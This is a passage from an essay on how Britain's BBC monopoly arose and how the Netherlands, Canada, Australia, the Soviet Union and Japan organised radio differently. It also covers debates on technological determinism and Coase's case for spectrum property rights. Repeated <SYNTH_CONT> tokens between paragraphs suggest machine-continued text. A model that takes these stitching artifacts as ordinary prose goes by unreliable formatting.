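Reith had been the only committee member to insist on continued protection, and in October a new Postmaster General largely granted it. The royalty and the ban on foreign sets would last until the end of 1924. People who built their own sets would pay 15 shillings for a licence, including an extra five to make up for the lost royalty. Those who had already built sets without a licence could get one at the same price without penalty. Within ten days the number of licences rose from 180,000 to 414,000. By the end of 1924 it had passed 1.1 million, enough to pay for broadcasting without the royalty.

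The settlement also strengthened the monopoly. The Postmaster General promised not to license any other broadcaster before the end of 1924. He reserved the right to license others in the two years after that, but said they would get none of the licence fee unless the company had refused to provide an adequate service. A rival that could not sell advertising or share the fee had no obvious way to pay for its programmes.

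### The Crawford Committee and the charter

The company's licence was due to expire at the end of 1926. According to Hansard (1926), the government asked a second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, to advise on the scope, management, control and finance of broadcasting after that date. Unlike the Sykes Committee, it included no one from the Post Office, the newspapers or the company.

Murray, the first witness, proposed more or less what the committee later recommended. He wanted to keep a single broadcaster, but as a public corporation whose programmes the Postmaster General would neither supervise in detail nor defend in Parliament. Reith agreed. He declined to speak for the company's shareholders and submitted his own memorandum on broadcasting as a public service. The listeners' societies also accepted the monopoly but asked for seats on its board. The Wireless League warned that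 people always distrust private monopolies.

Other industries mostly objected to competition from the BBC, regardless of who owned it. The newspapers wanted to keep their control over broadcast news. Music publishers complained that radio had cut the life of a popular song from a year to less than six months. A spokesman for the London theatres doubted that anyone could enjoy a play without seeing the actors' make-up.

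The committee reported in March 1926 that the American system of "uncontrolled transmission and reception" was unsuited to Britain and that broadcasting had to remain a monopoly. The new body would act as a "Trustee for the national interest" (quoted in Terra Media's *Official British media reports broadcasting*). Its members would be people of independent judgement, and trades and pressure groups would be limited to advisory committees.

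The government accepted most of this but created the body by royal charter. The Postmaster General, by now Sir William Mitchell-Thomson, explained that a statute might make the public see the body as "a creature of Parliament". A charter would also let it do anything not expressly ruled out, whereas an ordinary company could do only what its articles listed. The British Broadcasting Corporation began work on 1 January 1927 with a ten-year charter, five part-time governors and Reith as Director-General. The old company's shareholders got back the face value of their shares.

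The corporation was less independent than Murray's proposal suggested. Its licence allowed the Postmaster General to forbid any broadcast by written notice, to require official announcements, and to take over the stations in an emergency. He also set its income. The Post Office kept an eighth of the licence revenue for its own costs, and the corporation received 90 per cent of the remainder on the first million licences, 80 per cent on the second, 70 per cent on the third and 60 per cent on any beyond that. Two million licences would bring in £1 million, of which the corporation would receive £743,750.

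Reith thought these terms abominable and persuaded the governors to protest. Mitchell-Thomson hinted that he could replace all five of them, and Lord Clarendon, the chairman, gave way. Reith also failed to get a clause promising that nobody else would receive a licence. The monopoly therefore never appeared in the charter, and depended on successive Postmasters General choosing not to license a competitor.

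### Convenience, profit and public service

Historians can explain the monopoly by its convenience for officials, the commercial interests of manufacturers or an ideal of public service. Each explanation fits some of these events better than others.

The Post Office's engineer, E. H. Shaughnessy, told the Sykes Committee that if the Post Office had picked the best applicants, the rest would have accused it of favouritism, so the solution "seemed to be to make all the firms get together". The Post Office refused the *Daily Express* for the same reason. Officials also worried about interference and had heard alarming accounts of American "chaos", but those worries did not require a single broadcaster, since the Post Office was ready to license two in the summer of 1922.

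The manufacturers' interests explain why Britain had one broadcasting company instead of two. Marconi would not let a competitor use its patents, and with profits capped, none of the firms had much reason to pay for a rival set of programmes. Briggs finds that none of them was committed to competition in broadcasting. But commercial interest does not explain why a public corporation replaced the company in 1927. By then protection and royalties had ended, Marconi's set-making business had been losing money, and small assemblers were doing well without special privileges. The broadcasting company's directors did little to save it.

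Reith cannot have inspired the decision of 1922. He was a 34-year-old Scottish engineer who, by his own account, had never come across the word "broadcasting" until he read the company's job advertisement on 13 October, five days before its founding meeting. The company offered him the post of general manager in December. In June 1923 he told the Sykes Committee that a single broadcaster could have "a uniform policy of what can or cannot be done", and he developed the idea in his book *Broadcast Over Britain* the following year. Briggs divides Reith's idea of public service into four parts: no profit motive, national coverage, unified control, and high standards.

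The ideal partly predated Reith. In May 1922 Sir Henry Norman, who chaired the government's wireless subcommittee, predicted that broadcasting would take on a national character for which the state would have to be responsible. Brown recalled that officials had hoped to see the ether "worthily occupied". Ashley suggests that a much older English tradition of protecting society from markets may have helped turn regulators against a commercial system. That could help explain why Conservatives accepted a public corporation so readily in 1926, but in 1922 Kellaway was happy to leave broadcasting to private manufacturers.

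Reith mattered most in the second decision. He wrote in his diary in February 1926 that the company would have survived if he had firmly supported keeping it. He was not a neutral judge of his own importance, but Briggs agrees that nobody else could have effectively challenged the plan for a corporation. The Post Office also wanted a corporation, and Reith's support made it much easier to create one.

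### What the monopoly meant for programmes

Station directors sent their programmes to head office in advance, and Reith's standard applied everywhere. He thought that using broadcasting for entertainment alone insulted the public. When people complained that the company gave them what it thought they needed, he answered that "few know what they want and very few what they need". The company broadcast talks and lessons for schools alongside concerts, plays and dance music. *Confessions of a Monopoly* (Taylor and Polkinghorne, 2023) reports that the BBC deliberately broke up its schedule so that people would choose what to hear instead of leaving the set on all day.

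A listener who disliked the programme had little choice. The Radio Association asked the Crawford Committee for highbrow music on one wavelength and jazz on another. Reith agreed that listeners needed alternatives and planned to provide them through fewer, more powerful stations, but the BBC did not introduce a separate light programme until 1945.

Monopoly did help listeners outside the cities. Peter Eckersley, the company's chief engineer, estimated that a small relay station in a populous district would cost £2,000 to build and £1,500 a year to run, and might eventually bring in £25,000 a year in licence fees. A private owner who could keep that money would have built only in the towns. A single national broadcaster could use the surplus to reach the countryside, which Reith and Eckersley treated as a priority.

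The company avoided controversy, partly from caution and partly under pressure. In April 1923, after a talk about a building strike, the Postmaster General told the Commons that such speeches were undesirable. Brown told the Sykes Committee that the company was free to be as partisan as it liked, but that if it was, "I am quite sure that the Licence would never be renewed". The company did broadcast a few debates, including one on Communism with a Communist speaker. Reith asked for more freedom, and the Crawford Committee supported "a moderate amount" of controversial matter if the BBC treated it fairly. But in November 1926 Mitchell-Thomson banned the new corporation from broadcasting political, industrial or religious controversy, and the ban lasted until 1928.

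The newspapers also obtained restrictions. The company could broadcast only news bought from the agencies, and not before seven in the evening. Lord Riddell, who represented the newspaper owners, feared that a publican with a receiver would give his customers the racing results before they could buy a paper. In 1925 the newspapers still opposed a live description of the Derby. The charter finally allowed the BBC to collect its own news.

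The monopoly excluded kinds of broadcaster that existed in the United States. Kellaway's rule left out universities, churches, trade unions, shops and newspapers because none of them made wireless sets. Some could appear as guests, as American non-profit groups later had to on commercial stations, but none could run a station. In publishing, however, the BBC competed with private firms. Its weekly *Radio Times* carried advertisements, and the owners of the wireless magazines complained that the BBC was using its monopoly privileges against them. Taylor and Polkinghorne, working from internal letters, call the tactics of Reith and his colleagues surprisingly ruthless.

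### Coase's challenge

In *British Broadcasting*, the economist Ronald Coase (1950) argued that Britain had never properly tested the case for this monopoly. The Post Office had adopted it to solve an administrative problem, and the claim that it was better for listeners came later. The two committees then heard mostly from people who already accepted the monopoly. Neither committee published its evidence, so few outsiders could check their reasoning. Printing the Sykes minutes would have cost about £400. Coase read both committees' minutes in the Post Office's files.

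Coase also examined the arguments for the monopoly. A shortage of wavelengths limits the number of stations, but one organisation need not own them all. Nor does a licence fee have to go to a single body. He took most seriously Reith's argument that the country needed one programme policy. He thought it logical on its own assumptions, but said that accepting them meant coming close to a totalitarian philosophy, since a central authority would decide what everyone should hear. He believed the monopoly had survived partly because its supporters presented American commercial radio as the only alternative, "a horror against which the monopoly was a shield".

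In the BBC's defence, Reith wrote in 1949 that without "the brute force of monopoly" it might have had to play safe, count its listeners and give them whatever was already popular. On this view, competition would have changed the programmes even if every competitor had been a public body. The Crawford Committee heard some evidence for this from the music critic Percy Scholes, who had spent the autumn of 1925 in the United States and said that competition between stations there had not raised the standard of programmes. The listeners' societies, which had good reason to complain about a bad service, praised the BBC and wanted the monopoly to continue.

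This evidence compared the BBC with stations that relied on advertising or publicity, so it could not show how two or three broadcasters would have behaved if they had shared the licence fee and had a duty to serve the countryside. In June 1922 the manufacturers had outlined a similar arrangement, with two companies, a common treasurer and a committee to coordinate programmes, but by 1925 almost no witness was asking for it.

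## What did other countries build with the same technology?

By 1926 there were several alternatives to the BBC's monopoly besides American commercial radio, though Coase complained that the monopoly's defenders treated the American system as the only one. In the Netherlands, Protestants, Catholics, socialists and liberals took turns on one transmitter, and in Australia licence fees supported two competing broadcasters in the same city. Canada, the Soviet Union and Japan made the five decisions in other ways.

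### The Netherlands: airtime for associations

Dutch broadcasting began as a way to sell radio equipment. Hanso Idzerda, a manufacturer in The Hague, started broadcasting in November 1919 and later asked his listeners for money. They did not send enough, and he filed for bankruptcy in 1925, according to *A Short History of the Dutch Broadcasting Policy* (2021). By then a factory in Hilversum, a subsidiary of the electrical company Philips, had its own transmitter, and a committee called the HDO ran the programmes.

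Dutch society at the time was divided into "pillars". Catholics, Protestants and socialists each had their own newspapers, unions and sports clubs, and the liberals formed a looser fourth group. Protestants also founded a broadcaster, the NCRV, in 1924, and in 1925 Catholics founded the KRO and socialists the VARA. All three rented time on the Hilversum transmitter. The HDO, which became the AVRO in 1928, said it served the whole nation, but the other associations did not accept this.

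In *De omroepkwestie*, Melching uses the Philips archives to explain how the religious associations gained the advantage. Philips wanted good programmes because they sold receivers. In April 1926 its head, Anton Philips, wrote privately that the country needed a second transmitter so that the HDO could broadcast separately from the "sectarians". But the NCRV and the KRO applied together for the second wavelength, and in September a minister from a Protestant party gave it to them, pointing out that they were growing fast and did not seek a profit.

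Philips then changed sides. It wanted a quick legal settlement, and the NCRV, which had four cabinet ministers among its members, was more likely to get one than the HDO. The company lent the NCRV and the KRO a complete transmitter, and in return for their half of the new station, they mainly contributed their licence. According to Melching, they repaid only a small part of the loan. The station opened at Huizen in October 1927. When parliament told the minister in 1928 to divide airtime fairly, the two associations already occupied one of the country's two stations.

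The decree of 15 May 1930 gave the AVRO, KRO, NCRV and VARA 20 per cent of airtime each. Another 15 per cent went to a joint national programme, and 5 per cent to the small liberal-Protestant VPRO and a few other groups. This halved the AVRO's time, according to *Reymer publiceert fel omstreden Zendtijdbesluit*, in DBNL, the Dutch digital library. The previous minister had received a petition with 400,000 signatures asking for the AVRO to have its own transmitter, and that September about 140,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against the decree. The socialist VARA did better than it had expected, since it had long been willing to settle for a few hours within a national broadcaster.

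The settlement of 1930 did not base these shares on the number of subscribing members, although Dommering's *The Dutch Audiovisual Landscape* implies that it did. Hemels's *Der katholische Rundfunk im niederländischen Rundfunksystem von 1925 bis 1975* gives the AVRO 180,000 members that year, the KRO 80,000, and the NCRV and VARA 70,000 each. Dividing their combined time by membership would have given the AVRO 45 per cent of it instead of 25. The government had also rejected a state commission's plan, described in DBNL's *Zendtijdverdeling radio gehandhaafd*, for a single national broadcaster in which each association would have held shares in proportion to its following.

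Melching finds that the shares then stayed the same until the 1960s, regardless of how many people listened to each association. The Broadcasting Act of 1967, which came into force in 1969, based them on membership instead, though interim rules had begun the change in December 1965. The bill sent to the upper house (Eerste Kamer, *Nader gewijzigd ontwerp van wet tot regeling van de omroep (Omroepwet)*) put associations into three classes, starting at 100,000, 250,000 and 400,000 members, and gave them airtime in the ratio 1:3:5.

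Before the war, the associations relied on members' contributions and sales of their programme guides. The Netherlands had no licence fee until the German occupation. Anyone could listen without paying, as Idzerda's audience had done, but the associations could appeal to religious or political loyalty. They could also withhold their guides, each of which carried the listings of all the broadcasters, from people who did not pay. Hemels counts 161,000 members for the KRO in 1939, about twice as many as in 1930, while the AVRO had grown only to 197,000.

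Each association chose its own programmes and appointed its own managers. Dommering sees this as the system's main democratic strength, because no majority in parliament could take over the management of all the broadcasters. But the state censored them. Bergman (2013), in *Liberal or Radical?*, reports that a commission banned more than 1,000 programmes in whole or in part between 1930 and the war, almost 700 of them from the VARA. Revolutionary socialists never received a licence, although they met the formal requirements. The Dutch system therefore gave organised groups much more room than the American or British system did, but only if the governing parties tolerated them.

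### Canada: a public broadcaster among private stations

In the late 1920s private stations dominated Canadian broadcasting, and most of the programmes Canadians heard were foreign. The government appointed three men to recommend a national policy: the banker Sir John Aird, the newspaper editor Charles Bowman and the engineer Augustin Frigon. They visited the BBC in London and NBC in New York, then held public sessions in 25 Canadian cities. In their report of September 1929, reprinted by Bird (1988) in *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting*, they wrote that they had heard many different opinions, but that everyone agreed Canadian listeners wanted Canadian broadcasting. They worried that foreign programmes were giving young people "ideals and opinions that are not Canadian".

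They also criticised the private stations on economic grounds. The stations had no direct income from listeners, so they carried too much advertising, and they crowded into the cities while other populated areas had poor service. The report recommended that a single national company own every station in the country. The company would build seven transmitters of about 50,000 watts each, and a director in each province would have full control of the programmes broadcast there. One private station in each area would keep operating until the new transmitters were ready, and the rest would close. The law did not entitle their owners to compensation, but the commissioners wanted them to receive it anyway.

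Canada could not simply copy Britain's funding model, because it had fewer people and far more territory to cover. The commission estimated that the stations would cost $3.2 million to build and at least $2.5 million a year to run. It proposed raising the licence fee from $1 to $3 (the British fee was worth about $2.40), which would bring in $900,000 from the existing 300,000 licence holders. Sponsors would pay roughly $700,000 to have their names announced before and after programmes, though they could not praise their goods. A federal subsidy of $1 million a year would cover the rest of the running costs. Unlike the British monopoly, the Canadian one would have relied on advertisers for about a quarter of its income.

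The Depression and a dispute over whether the provinces or the federal government controlled radio delayed a decision. Meanwhile, stations in Toronto and Montreal joined the American networks. Graham Spry and Alan Plaunt founded the Canadian Radio League in 1930 to campaign for public broadcasting. Spry told a parliamentary committee that the choice was between "the State or the United States". Many newspapers supported the League, partly because they did not want to lose advertising to radio. The private stations organised their own lobby.

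In 1932 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, ruled in favour of federal control. That May, Parliament created a three-member Canadian Radio Broadcasting Commission to run public stations and regulate the private ones for as long as those "continued to exist", but the commission never had enough money to replace them. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) took over in 1936. Like the BBC, it had a board of governors and a licence fee, but it also sold advertising. It relied on private stations to carry its programmes where it had no transmitter. The CBC also regulated the private stations, so their owners had to obey a body that competed with them for listeners and advertisers.

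### Australia: sealed sets, then two classes of station

Australia first tried to make listeners pay by controlling the receiver. Under the Australian Government's *Wireless Telegraphy Regulations* (1923), which took effect that August, the minister licensed stations, listeners and dealers. Each station had its own wavelength and set its own subscription, from which the Postmaster-General took ten shillings. Dealers sold sets sealed to receive only the stations the buyer had subscribed to. The scheme in effect made stations compete for subscribers.

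Australia's sealed-set scheme failed within a year. Hocking (2025), in *Radio Broadcasting and Identity in the Southern British World 1929-1939*, reports that Australians had bought only 1,400 licences by June 1924. Listeners could easily unseal their sets, and some people complained that traders ignored the system when selling them. In March, the magazine Wireless Weekly (1924) had complained that two Sydney stations had broadcast good programmes daily for months, "yet, the public will not buy" the sealed receivers. According to the NFSA, Australia's national film and sound archive, the scheme had attracted businesses in only three cities, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Britain's restriction to approved sets, in force at the same time, ran into a similar difficulty. Both schemes depended on people buying a ready-made receiver and leaving it unaltered.

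Australian Prime Minister Stanley Bruce announced on 11 July 1924 that the government would permit open sets (*New Wireless Regulations*, *Radio*, 1924). Six days later, the government issued the *Wireless Telegraphy Regulations* (1924), which replaced the 1923 rules. The new regulations let the minister revoke, without compensation, the licence of anyone who broke them.

The new scheme had two classes of station. A-class stations were funded by licence fees, while B-class stations had to earn their own income, mostly from advertising. A correspondent's report, the Daily Telegraph's *Australia and Wireless* (1924), explains that the fee depended on the listener's distance from the station and that the government kept five shillings of it. Sydney and Melbourne had two A-class stations each, and the other state capitals had one. Licence sales grew quickly, and by 1928 there were 270,000 licences.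 B-class owners included an electrical supplier and the Trades and Labour Council, whose station 2KY let Australian unions broadcast their own views. Many B-class stations earned little from advertising at first.

Ernest Fisk, who ran the equipment company Amalgamated Wireless, defended the mixture as a middle way between Britain and America. He compared the BBC's monopoly to "attempting to have only one theatre in London". The A-class stations did not prosper equally. By Hocking's account, the most profitable was Melbourne's 3LO, whose owners included theatres, big shops and a newspaper, and for three years its state, Victoria, had more than half of all Australian licence sales.

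Australia's Royal Commission on Wireless (1927) advised against direct government control but wanted the Postmaster-General's department to supervise the whole system. In 1928 the government announced it would nationalise the A-class stations. The department took over the transmitters, and a private firm, the Australian Broadcasting Company, won a three-year contract to supply the programmes. The firm could not sell advertising, and its contract required it to favour material that would "tend to elevate the mind". A public body, the Australian Broadcasting Commission (ABC), replaced the firm in 1932. The B-class stations, which had no duty to elevate their listeners, remained commercial and told the public that they gave people what they wanted.

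### The Soviet Union: broadcasting by wire

The Soviet government put radio under its commissariat for posts and telegraphs in 1918, and the system included no private stations. Lenin described radio as a newspaper "without paper" and "without distances". From 1924 citizens could own receivers if they registered them. For the next four years a joint-stock company called Radioperedacha made many of the programmes, although its shareholders were public bodies such as the state news agency. The post commissariat took over its work in 1928, and in 1933 a radio committee directly under the central government became responsible for all broadcasting. Censors checked scripts before broadcast.

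Most Soviet listeners had a loudspeaker on a wire instead of a radio set. A local exchange received a station with good equipment, amplified the sound and sent it by cable to loudspeakers in homes, factories, clubs and streets. Listeners could change the volume but not the station, which the exchange chose for everyone connected to it. The exchange could also add local announcements. Official statistics for 1940 show about 5.9 million wired loudspeakers and 1.1 million radio receivers, so 84 per cent of receiving points were on wires. The share of listeners on wires may have been higher, since a loudspeaker in a factory or a square served far more people than a set in a flat.

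Wired broadcasting suited the Soviet Union on grounds of cost and control. A loudspeaker was much cheaper than a valve receiver and needed no power supply of its own, which mattered in a country where few villages had electricity and factories made few valves. Listeners paid a subscription for a loudspeaker or a receiver, and the state budget supplied the rest of the funding. The wired system also kept out foreign stations. The technology did not require this, since private relay companies in Britain and the Netherlands used similar equipment in the 1930s to bring their subscribers foreign programmes as well as domestic ones.

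### Japan: three stations made into one

The Japanese government, like the British, had more applicants than it wanted to license. A 1915 law reserved wireless for the state unless the Minister of Communications permitted a private installation. In December 1923, three months after an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo, the ministry issued rules for private broadcasting stations. Newspapers, equipment makers and other businesses applied. The ministry wanted one station each for Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya, and told the applicants in each city to combine. The applicants struggled to agree on terms, and in 1924 the ministry decided to license only non-profit associations. The Tokyo station opened in March 1925, and the other two followed that summer.

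A year later the ministry pressed the three associations to merge. It argued, much as Eckersley had in Britain, that a single organisation could extend the service to the whole country. The Osaka association resisted, partly because it objected to former ministry officials taking senior posts. The merger went ahead in August 1926 and created Nippon Hoso Kyokai, the Japan Broadcasting Corporation (NHK).

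Like the BBC, NHK had a national monopoly, carried no advertising and was funded by a listener fee, which the report in Bird puts at about $6 a year, more than twice the British charge. But the ministry approved NHK's senior appointments, inspected programmes before broadcast and prohibited political argument. An official could also order a transmission cut off while it was on the air. The British Postmaster General could ban any BBC broadcast, but he did not check each day's programmes beforehand.

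### The systems side by side

The table describes each system in the year given. In Germany, regional companies made the programmes and the post office owned the transmitters. Britain and Japan had similar arrangements for who could transmit, who owned the stations and who paid, but Japanese officials controlled the programmes much more closely. The table has two answers to most of the questions for Canada and Australia, because public and private stations operated side by side there.

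| Country and year | Who could transmit | Who owned the stations | Who paid | Who controlled programmes | Who supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1934 | Licensed applicants, mostly companies | The licence holders | Mostly advertisers | Station owners, networks and sponsors | Federal Communications Commission |
| Britain, 1927 | The BBC | The BBC | Listeners, through a licence fee | The BBC's governors and Director-General | Postmaster General |
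| Netherlands, 1930 | Four large associations and several small ones | Philips's subsidiary at Hilversum; Philips, the NCRV and the KRO at Huizen | Members and buyers of programme guides | Each association, subject to censorship | The responsible minister and a censorship commission |
| Canada, 1936 | The CBC and private stations | The CBC and private owners | Listeners and advertisers | The CBC and private owners | The CBC, including for private stations |
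| Australia, 1932 | The ABC and private stations | The Postmaster-General's department and private owners | Listeners for the ABC; mostly advertisers for private stations | The ABC and private owners | Postmaster-General |
| Soviet Union, 1933 | State bodies | The state | The state and listeners | The state radio committee | The government, the Communist Party and censors |
| Japan, 1926 | NHK | NHK | Listeners, through a fee | NHK, subject to inspection in advance | Ministry of Communications |
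| Germany, 1926 | Regional companies | The post office | Listeners, through a fee | Regional companies, with political oversight committees | The post office, the interior ministry and the states |

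## How much did the technology itself determine?

All eight countries in the table had vacuum tubes and the same physics, yet no two gave the same answers to all five questions. People use the term "technological determinism" for at least three different claims, and this variety refutes only one of them.

### Three versions of determinism

In the 1920s, states with the same radio equipment built substantially different broadcasting systems. If strong determinism were right, those systems would have been much the same, whatever the states' politics. A strong determinist can still say that the systems would converge in time, but that is a forecast about later decades and does not explain why they differed in the 1920s.

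Weak determinism is the claim that technology only narrows the choice of arrangements. If it is right, some arrangements will fail wherever a state tries them. Restricted receivers may be one example, since listeners got round both Australia's sealed sets and Britain's approved sets. Letting stations choose their own frequencies may be another, since American reception deteriorated within months when stations had that freedom in the second half of 1926. But some of these limits applied only to certain equipment. The Soviet government connected most listeners by wire, which gave it the control over reception that the Australian government had failed to get from sealed sets.

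Some political scientists defend another version, in which technology shapes institutions through states' competition for military and economic power. States that use an important technology badly lose wars or markets, or copy their rivals before that happens, so the arrangements that use it well spread. This is a claim about groups of states over long periods, and it can be true even if each government had a real choice at the time. If it holds for radio, arrangements should have converged where a bad one would have weakened a state against its rivals, and continued to vary elsewhere.

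The military uses of radio fit this prediction. Naval powers that disagreed about Marconi's contracts all exempted their own stations from most of the 1906 rules, and the US Navy backed the founding of RCA to keep a powerful transmitter out of British hands. Broadcasting fits less well. Rivalry with the American networks led Canada to create a public broadcaster instead of copying them. Sealed sets disappeared because Australian listeners rejected them, with no foreign rival involved. Defeat in 1945 brought new broadcasting systems to Germany and Japan, but neither country lost the war because of how it had organised radio. Competition between states probably explains why all of them adopted radio and kept part of the spectrum for their armed forces, but it explains little about who paid for broadcasts.

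### Williams and the set in the living room

Williams (1974), a British cultural critic, argues in *Television* that broadcasting seems inevitable in hindsight because so many countries adopted the same few decisions that people stopped seeing them as decisions. He was especially interested in the easily overlooked choice to send programmes to individual homes, and saw "nothing in the technology to make this inevitable". Receivers could have been put in public places instead, as in Nazi Germany, where the party installed them in the streets and organised compulsory group listening.

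Williams thought broadcasting was directed at the home because of how people had come to live. Industrial work had broken up older settlements and scattered families, while better wages and shorter hours let people invest in a small family home. These families depended on jobs and prices set elsewhere and were affected by distant wars, so they needed news from outside. By about 1924 manufacturers had worked out how to build a small, simple home receiver, which they sold to these families. They invested in transmitting and receiving before anybody had much idea what to broadcast, and at first filled the time with concerts, plays and sporting events that were happening anyway. Williams saw the same preference for the home in television, where people accepted a far worse picture than in a cinema because the set also brought them news, music and sport without their having to go out.

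Williams then compared countries and concluded that the technology "was in no way determining". American manufacturers were too powerful for the government to control. The British state struck a bargain with manufacturers, and most western European states of similar size regulated broadcasting directly. Williams's main opponent was the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that a medium has the same effects regardless of who runs it, which would imply that it hardly matters whether a country has NBC or the BBC.

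A determinist can accept most of this history and still object that group listening flourished where the state compelled it, as in Germany, or where few people could afford a receiver or had electricity to run one, as in the Soviet Union. (Williams overlooked the Soviet case when he called the German one the only developed example.) Where households could buy a cheap set and choose for themselves, they listened at home. The countries Williams described also differed in other ways, but they all had a few transmitters and a great many receivers.

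Williams conceded part of this. He rejected the idea that a society simply gets the technology it wants as firmly as he rejected determinism. In his view, to determine something is to set limits and exert pressures without controlling the result. He traced broadcasting's constant trouble over money to its basic design, since anyone with a tunable set receives every programme without paying. His best example is that schools for the British poor, which taught pupils to read the Bible but not to write, could not stop them from reading radical newspapers too. This position is very close to weak determinism. The two still differ on where the limits come from, because Williams counted the distribution of power and capital among them, while a determinist would point to the equipment.

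### What did not vary

Some features of broadcasting were nearly the same everywhere. Transmitting required a licence or other permission from the state, a few people spoke while many listened, governments or companies tried to reach the whole nation, and professionals decided who came to the microphone. Comparing countries cannot show why, because a technical condition and a practice that are both present in every country might still be unrelated. But it helps to look at when each practice began and whether it continued where its supposed technical reason was missing.

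Governments licensed wireless before broadcasting began. Britain required a licence in 1904, when there were few stations to interfere with one another, and the first reason Selborne gave was national defence. Japan reserved wireless for the state in 1915. Shared state interests explain these laws better than crowded airwaves do. In the United States, however, the government registered everyone who applied until the channels were full. Congress gave officials real power to refuse applicants only in 1927, apparently because the airwaves had become crowded.

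States agreed on requiring permission to transmit but disagreed about receivers, as weak determinism predicts. Interference gave them all a reason to license transmitters. Receivers take up no room in the spectrum, apart from the few that gave off waves of their own, so interference was no reason to license them. Britain, Australia and Japan charged people for permission to listen, while the United States never did and the Netherlands did not until the German occupation.

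A shortage of channels explains much of the imbalance between speakers and listeners. If each of the 600,000 Americans who had receivers in 1922 had wanted to transmit on the 90 channels available in 1927, more than 6,600 people would have had to share each channel. Many could have transmitted at once from different places at very low power, as amateurs did on their own wavelengths, but they could not all have reached the whole country. Political control also limited who could speak. A Soviet loudspeaker exchange carried only what the authorities chose, even though it sent sound by cable, where distant transmitters could not interfere.

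The push for national coverage came partly from costs. A programme that costs $1,000 to make costs ten cents a head for an audience of 10,000 and a tenth of a cent for an audience of a million. With this incentive, American companies built networks without any order from the state. Governments in Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union also had political reasons for wanting national coverage.

Professional control of the microphone depended least on the technology. AT&T had offered to let anyone speak who paid a toll, and the Federal Radio Commission considered and rejected requiring stations to carry all speakers. Members of the Dutch associations could at least choose an organisation whose managers shared their beliefs. Because there are only so many hours in a day, somebody had to select the speakers, but it did not have to be a professional broadcaster.

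### Did scarcity require a regulator?

American courts justified regulating radio on the grounds that channels were scarce. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote for the Supreme Court in 1943 that there was "a fixed natural limitation upon the number of stations" that could operate without interference. Frankfurter thought radio had needed regulation as much as the car had needed traffic control.

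In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Coase replied that this misunderstood the problem. Land, labour and capital are scarce too, but in America a commission does not usually allocate them. If one person grew wheat on a field while another used it as a car park, both would fail. The law prevents this by giving somebody an exclusive right to the field, which the owner can sell. Coase proposed that the government define similar rights to frequencies and auction them. He thought prices would be especially useful because radio had so many uses. He asked why a commission should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi firm, an oil company looking for deposits or a broadcaster (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*, 2023).

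The channel that Zenith shared with General Electric illustrates the idea. Suppose one more evening on it was worth $500 to Zenith and $300 to General Electric. If General Electric owned the evening, Zenith could buy it for $400 and each company would be $100 better off. If Zenith already owned it, General Electric would not offer enough to get it. Zenith would broadcast in both cases, and the original ownership would affect only how much money each company ended up with. Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It holds only if bargaining is cheap. If finding the owner and agreeing on terms cost more than the $200 gain from the trade, the evening would stay with whoever had it first.

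Coase was unsure at first whether the cost of bargaining over frequencies would be low enough. He told the magazine Reason that he changed his mind when he found that property rights had been forming in the early years of broadcasting. The commission was unconvinced when he presented the proposal there in 1959, and the first question was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

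Coase believed that American lawmakers had never thought seriously about using prices. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, agrees that property rights would have been better, but argues that Congress knew about them and rejected them. In his account, the Commerce Department protected whoever had used a frequency first, and this worked from 1920 until Hoover stopped enforcing it in July 1926. Stations then turned to the courts. That autumn the *Chicago Tribune*'s publisher, which owned the station WGN, won an injunction in Illinois against Oak Leaves, a station that had moved too close to WGN's frequency. The judge ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. The Hudson Institute's *The Political Spectrum* (2015) reproduces a newspaper report that the court had found the idea of the air as a "free commons" unsound.

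Three months later Congress passed the Radio Act. Senator Clarence Dill, its author, later wrote that the purpose had been "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths". Hazlett sees the Act as a bargain between established broadcasters and politicians. In his account, the broadcasters accepted a duty to serve the public interest and in return gained protection from newcomers, who could have claimed any empty frequency under a first-use rule. Politicians gained influence over programmes, which the constitutional guarantee of free speech would otherwise have denied them. Dill recalled that commercial broadcasters had been the first to suggest the public interest standard.

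Hazlett's evidence shows that property rights were a real possibility and that Congress acted to stop them. *From Free Privilege to Regulation* (Kruse 2011) traces the broadcasters' claims back to wireless companies before the First World War, so the idea was not new in 1926. It is less clear that a working system of rights existed. Before July 1926 stations depended on Hoover's informal arrangements, which gave them only weak property rights because the rights would disappear if he stopped enforcing them. The courts had also held in 1923 that he could not turn newcomers away. The Oak Leaves case offered a better basis, but it was a single state court ruling about two stations in the same area. Scholars disagree about its importance. Moss and Fein cite Charlotte Twight, who points out that Congress had begun moving towards a new law months earlier, and Hugh Aitken, who thinks the case could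 have set a precedent for the whole industry.

Radio signals were also hard to treat as property. A station's whistling interference reached far beyond its audience, and its strength changed from hour to hour. An owner in Chicago might have had to bargain with, or sue, dozens of stations in other states and some in Canada. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) answers that regulators face the same physics, so it is unfair to compare imperfect markets with a perfect regulator. That is a good reply in principle, but it leaves open whether markets or regulators would have done better with the equipment of 1927. *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s* (Jackson, 2023) argues that it is a myth that property rights were the better option in that period, and that people believe it because they ignore the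 constraints policymakers faced.

Moss and Fein make a political objection, arguing that some lawmakers understood that property rights could prevent interference but feared that a few owners would buy up the most powerful means of influencing voters. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that Americans would never let a single group control broadcasting. On this reading, Congress would have accepted a market if there had been no obvious limit on the number of stations, or if stations had had no political influence. Makers of radio sets also wanted regulation, according to the economics website ProMarket, so support for the Act went well beyond the established broadcasters in Hazlett's bargain.

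Moss and Fein admit that their explanation, fear of political monopoly, does not account for why the government also regulated users of radio who did not broadcast, or why it did not widen the broadcast band to make room for more stations, a step the big radio companies opposed. Hazlett's account explains both more easily. Within four years of Congress creating the commission, two networks had most of American broadcasting. That was a poor result if Congress wanted many independent voices, but it does not prove that the lawmakers were insincere.

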